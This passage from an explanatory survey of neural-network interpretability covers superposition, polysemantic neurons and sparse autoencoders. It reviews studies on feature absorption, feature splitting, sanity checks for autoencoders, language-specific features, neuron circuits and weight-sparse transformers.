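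Suppose a layer has 28,672 neurons, as in LLaMA-2 70B, and represents 100,000 features in such an ideal arrangement. The theorems would then guarantee that it can represent any 100 features active at once. If the active features are random and 99% certainty is enough, that number rises to about 190 on average. The proofs don't show that training finds such an arrangement, and the features of a real model are neither all-or-nothing nor independent.

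They also concern only storage. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a layer needs more room to compute new features than to store old ones. The number of sparse features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width m. But a network of fixed depth and numerical precision can produce only about m²/log m outputs if it must be able to perform any task in certain families of logical tasks.

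### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, a layer might have two neurons and only two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere with each other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between features, which stay the same when the axes rotate.

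A neuron can also become polysemantic by accident during training, which is called incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with at least as many neurons as features, where every feature could have its own neuron. The random starting weights sometimes align several features most closely with the same neuron. Noise, or a training rule that favors having few active neurons, can then keep them there. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about 26% of the neurons would have two or more features and 37% would have none.

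Or the task itself may call for neurons that mix their inputs. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network that learned to multiply x and y using neurons that respond to their sum or their difference. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that each neuron responds to both, and might call the neurons polysemantic, although the network has more neurons than inputs.

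### Evidence from language models

The most direct test would be to count features. If a layer represents more independent features than it has neurons, some of them must overlap. If it represents fewer, researchers could look for a rotation of the axes that gives each feature its own axis. Pairings that arise by accident should vary at random between networks with different starting weights and become rarer in wider layers. Superposition predicts less random pairings, because toy networks tended to overlap features that never occurred together.

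Researchers can't yet make that count for a language model's neurons because they don't have a reliable list of the model's features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. The online essay says superposition probably causes a substantial share of it, but gives no example of a neuron in a real model whose polysemanticity definitely has another cause.

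GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 numbers in its residual stream, so the vectors for tokens can't all be perpendicular, and some must overlap. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2025 study that treats tokens as features and predicts that interference between them makes a model's loss fall in proportion to 1/width. In open language models, the loss fell in proportion to 1/width^0.91, which is close to the prediction. But this result concerns the step that turns the final vector into word scores, not the neurons, and other mechanisms might produce a similar exponent.

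The evidence for superposition in neurons is indirect. Elhage and colleagues note that real networks, like their toy ones, often have monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. However, incidental polysemanticity would also leave some neurons with one feature and others with several, so this mix doesn't favour superposition. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. The first feed-forward layers of language models are also extremely polysemantic, which fits a role such as telling apart a token's many possible meanings, each of them rare. The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers fit this too.

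A better test compares whole networks. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that two networks with identical features can look very different if they overlap those features in different ways. By their formula, two networks that each randomly pack the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons would have a similarity of about 0.09, where 1 means identical. In pretrained vision and language models, they found that features extracted by sparse autoencoders were more similar between models than the raw activations were, as superposition predicts. Features that lay at an angle to the neurons without overlapping wouldn't produce this gap, because rotating the axes doesn't change the similarity score. But the autoencoders may also raise the similarity by discarding whatever is peculiar to one model.

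Some reports of polysemanticity provide little evidence about any of these causes. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that activate most strongly on positive film reviews with the 30% that activate most strongly on negative ones. The two groups overlap by more than 60%, which the paper considers a high degree of polysemanticity. But all the texts are English film reviews, so a neuron that responds only to films would be in both groups.

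### Concepts without a name

All of this assumes that the things a polysemantic neuron responds to are unrelated. Perhaps the neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" detects a single property of text that helps prediction but that people have never named. The neuron would then be monosemantic, and the researchers' list of concepts would be incomplete.

Elhage and colleagues allow for this, since they don't require a feature to be something people understand. They provisionally define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, but it suggests an experiment. The phrases probably share a feature if larger models have one neuron for both, and probably don't if larger models have a separate neuron for each.

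A neuron that seems to respond to several concepts sometimes responds to a single concept that researchers missed, and that concept can be ordinary. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank". They took 407 words that each have unrelated meanings and compared the feed-forward activations at these words in different sentences. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word used with two meanings produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the different words.

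They also measured how much more the word matters than its meaning:

(similarity for same word, different meaning − similarity for different word, same meaning) / (similarity when both are the same − similarity when both differ)

In GPT-2 this ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, so later activations depend less on the word itself. About 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word. The test used ambiguous words, so this figure would be lower on ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected GPT-2's polysemanticity scores for this effect, only about 10% of the neurons labelled polysemantic lost that label. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 neurons that responded most reliably and specifically to each word.

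For the remaining neurons, the objection can't be disproved without a separate test because, as with grandmother cells, one can always redefine the concept to fit whatever activates the neuron. A proposed concept should at least predict which new texts will activate the neuron. Finding a theme in texts already known to activate it isn't enough, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found themes just as often for random directions in BERT as for its neurons.

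A second test is whether the same grouping appears in other models. A property that helps to predict text should be useful to any model trained on the same text, but Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts for only about 1% to 4% of neurons in separately trained copies. This is evidence against most polysemantic neurons each representing a single hidden concept, although another model might represent the same concept with several neurons. Finding the same grouping in several models would also be weak evidence for a hidden concept. If superposition favours overlaps between features that never occur together, different models could combine the same unrelated features.

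The three neurons that together pick out "social security" are hard for the objection to explain, because each neuron also responds to a different set of other phrases. A defender would have to suppose that there are three unnamed concepts and that "social security" happens to be the one phrase that belongs to all of them. Superposition explains this pattern without hidden concepts. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that shared a neuron were unrelated, because all the features were random and independent of each other.

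The objection does hold in the multiplication network. A neuron that seems to respond to both x and y really responds to x + y, a quantity the network uses in its own right. A researcher can check this by raising x and lowering y by the same amount, which should leave the neuron's activation unchanged.

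## Replacing the neuron as the unit of explanation, and the case for keeping it

If a model stores its features in overlapping directions, a list of those directions would explain it better than a list of its neurons. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to produce such a list. Some researchers think the field gave up on neurons too early, or that developers could train models whose neurons are easier to interpret.

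### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a version with two parts. If x is the list of a layer's activations on one token, the encoder computes a value for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one direction per feature:

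rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the direction that the encoder compares with the input, dᵢ is the feature's own direction, with length 1, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. Training minimises

average of (length of x − rebuilt x)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Without this penalty, a list with more features than neurons could rebuild the same x in infinitely many ways. For example, the three directions in the toy network's triangle add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) equals w₁, but it also equals 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Both versions are exact, but the first has a penalty of λ and the second 4λ, so training favours the first, which has a single active feature.

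### The first comparison with neurons

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features.

One of the researchers then scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of each unit's activations, so the scores did not depend only on the strongest ones. A score above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable, and a 0 meant that the researcher could not even guess what it represented. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. In an automatic test, the language model Claude used descriptions of the units to predict which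 words they promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The gap is large, but it is based on the judgments of one annotator, who was also an author. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

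### Whether a feature is a grandmother cell

One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron is equivalent to it. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons.

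In the model, Arabic script corresponds to a pattern over dozens of neurons that also take part in other patterns, which is closer to Hebb's cell assemblies than to a grandmother cell. The autoencoder translates this shared code into a nearly dedicated one, so the single unit that resembles a grandmother cell for Arabic script exists only in the autoencoder.

Even this feature matches Arabic imperfectly. It is also active on Farsi and Urdu, so it represents the Arabic script rather than the language. It is often inactive on the Arabic article "al-", where a second Arabic feature is active instead.

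### Feature splitting

Plaut and McClelland had asked how finely a theory of dedicated cells should divide a concept such as toast. Autoencoders raise the same question, because the features they find depend on how many they are set to learn. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as random-looking letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three: one responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third more to strings that encoded ordinary text, which the researchers discovered only by decoding them. With 16,384 features there were many more for base64. In a still larger set, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts.

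Researchers call this feature splitting. The finer features can be real, since the model makes different predictions after a digit than after a letter. Bricken and colleagues suspect that an ideal, complete list of features exists and that shorter lists summarise it. Until someone finds such a list, whether a concept gets one feature or several depends partly on how many features the researcher asked for.

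### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious problem. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a feature that seemed to respond to tokens beginning with S was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" by a direction s and "short" by a direction t, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. On the word "short", the activations contain s + t. Two separate features would each need a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature with the direction (s + t)/√2 can rebuild the same vector with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Since "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder can include s in the feature for "short" and keep the general feature off without making the reconstruction less accurate.

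Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only when another did. In Gemma, ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S direction from that feature.

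They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. A feature that seems to detect deception could therefore miss particular kinds of deception, and its strongest examples would not reveal the gap.

### Where the method stands in 2026

Researchers later trained autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Enthusiasm peaked in 2024. A researcher's blog post, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, describes the disappointment that followed and calls it an overcorrection.

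Some of the disappointment is justified. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four current types of autoencoder on this data. Each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally look like success, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, so the task is possible in principle.

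Real models come with no list of true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that were partly random. In one version, each feature's direction stayed fixed at its random starting value. In another, it could move only as long as its cosine with that value stayed at 0.8 or more. In a third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed. The partly random versions did almost as well as the ordinary ones:

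| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a property with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one attribute without others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These versions are less random than they sound. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, so it can learn a good deal. The result shows that high scores on these tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. It doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, because these versions can learn too.

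### Language features

The search for language neurons can be compared with a similar search among autoencoder features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the entropy method to about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B. It kept a feature if, in some language, the feature was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples, and if its activation rate in every other language was less than half as high. Across 15 languages, 540 features met these criteria.

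Suppressing one language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language and affected other languages less than suppressing language neurons did. Part of this advantage may come from stricter selection, since the entropy method doesn't exclude neurons that are nearly as active in a second language. English responded differently from the other languages. Strengthening a language's features made the model more likely to write in that language, but large increases also produced incoherent text.

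Andrylie and colleagues also identified the language of a text by counting how many of each language's features were active. This worked almost as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool, while counting language neurons worked poorly. In Gemma 2, however, features and neurons did about equally well.

The features are not as specific as their descriptions suggest. A "Turkish" feature also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words. Some Korean features are described as being about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Those descriptions probably cover only the strongest activations, as many descriptions of neurons do. A feature had to be active in nearly every example of its language to be selected, and few Korean sentences are about King Sejong.

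### Activation ranges

Separating a neuron's concepts might not require an autoencoder if each concept corresponds to a different level of activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* tests this idea on the numbers in a layer's output vector, which it calls neurons, rather than on feed-forward units. For each number and each topic, such as sport or business, the paper calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the number's values on texts about that topic, then assigns the topic the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ.

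To erase a topic, they set a number to zero only when its value fell within that topic's range. They compared this with setting the same numbers to zero on every text, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when sorting texts by topic:

| Model and texts | Erased topic, always zero | Erased topic, range only | Other topics, always zero | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
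| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia entries | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges erased the topic almost as thoroughly and did less damage to the other topics and to Llama's general ability to predict text. For the news topics, perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with ranges and to 12.8 without them.

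Some of this advantage is automatic, because the range for a topic contains nearly all of a number's values on that topic, so the intervention can only be milder on other topics. The losses in Llama show that it often isn't much milder, because the ranges for different topics overlap heavily. The researchers also changed 50% of the layer's numbers in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama, so these results are weak evidence about any single number.

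### Sparse circuits of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Transluce and Stanford, argues that neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the feed-forward block's output, which has no activation function of its own, instead of the activations of its hidden units. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the output made circuits about 100 times larger.

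The test was the choice between singular and plural verbs. To see whether a set of neurons is enough for the task, the researchers replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages and calculated

faithfulness = (score with the set − score with no neurons) / (score of the full model − score with no neurons)

where the score is the model's preference for the right verb form, and "no neurons" means that every activation is an average. About 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1, and averaging only those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. A circuit made of autoencoder features needed to be about as large.

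A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but it doesn't show that those neurons are monosemantic, because they may respond to other things in other text. The test sentences followed only four templates. In sentences about parents and managers, a neuron that responds to both plural nouns and ice hockey would appear to respond only to plural nouns.

The researchers also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made it name the capitals of other states. An earlier study had used a kind of transcoder to find the same six groups in another model. *Transcoders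 find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes how a transcoder imitates a feed-forward block with a wider one in which few units are active. The Transluce researchers already knew the six groups when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, which makes the agreement less surprising.

Their result for a single neuron is stronger. They scaled one "say a capital" neuron to between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 such questions. This changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. Huang and colleagues had found no neuron in GPT-2 XL that could change an answer in the expected way.

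### Models with mostly zero weights

Developers could also train models to have neurons that are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues tried this by limiting how many neurons could be active at once, but gave up. They explain why with a simple example, in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model predicts the word perfectly there but has to guess among three words in the other contexts. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, but its loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two unrelated meanings, even without superposition.

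In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and works in two steps:

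1. The first feed-forward block produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, which raises the score of the matching mark.

The researchers understood another circuit well enough to predict its mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

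Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The OpenAI researchers do not expect the method to reach the most capable models, but they hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things.

### Coverage, specificity and the need for a second network

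Researchers can measure how much the features leave out by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. In Bricken and colleagues' model, 4,096 features preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the feed-forward block provides, and 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The layer's neurons together leave nothing out, but that is of little use if nobody can describe most of them.

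*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) measured coverage more strictly, for single weights rather than neurons. A language model wrote a short rule for when a weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. A rule counted as good if this restored at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight everywhere, and if keeping the weight only where the rule did *not* apply restored at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model reliably had such a rule, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. Weight sparsity helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short explanation, and knowing when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does.

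Interventions on features were more specific than interventions on neurons in the language experiments, but they can still affect other concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* also applied its method to autoencoder features, and changing a feature only within a range harmed other concepts less than removing it entirely. Many features must therefore carry more than one concept too. Absorption can also make an intervention do too little, because suppressing a general feature leaves the concept intact wherever a more specific feature has absorbed it.

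Features, unlike neurons, depend on a second network, the autoencoder. They vary with the number of features it can learn and the strength of its sparsity penalty, and researchers have to train a new autoencoder for each layer they study. Researchers can follow a neuron through a model's training without one. The best evidence that features are more than a product of the autoencoder comes from two models that Bricken and colleagues trained from different random starts. A typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron.

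Explaining a weight-sparse model itself requires no autoencoder. To explain an ordinary model, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so explaining an existing model this way requires both a second model and a set of autoencoders.
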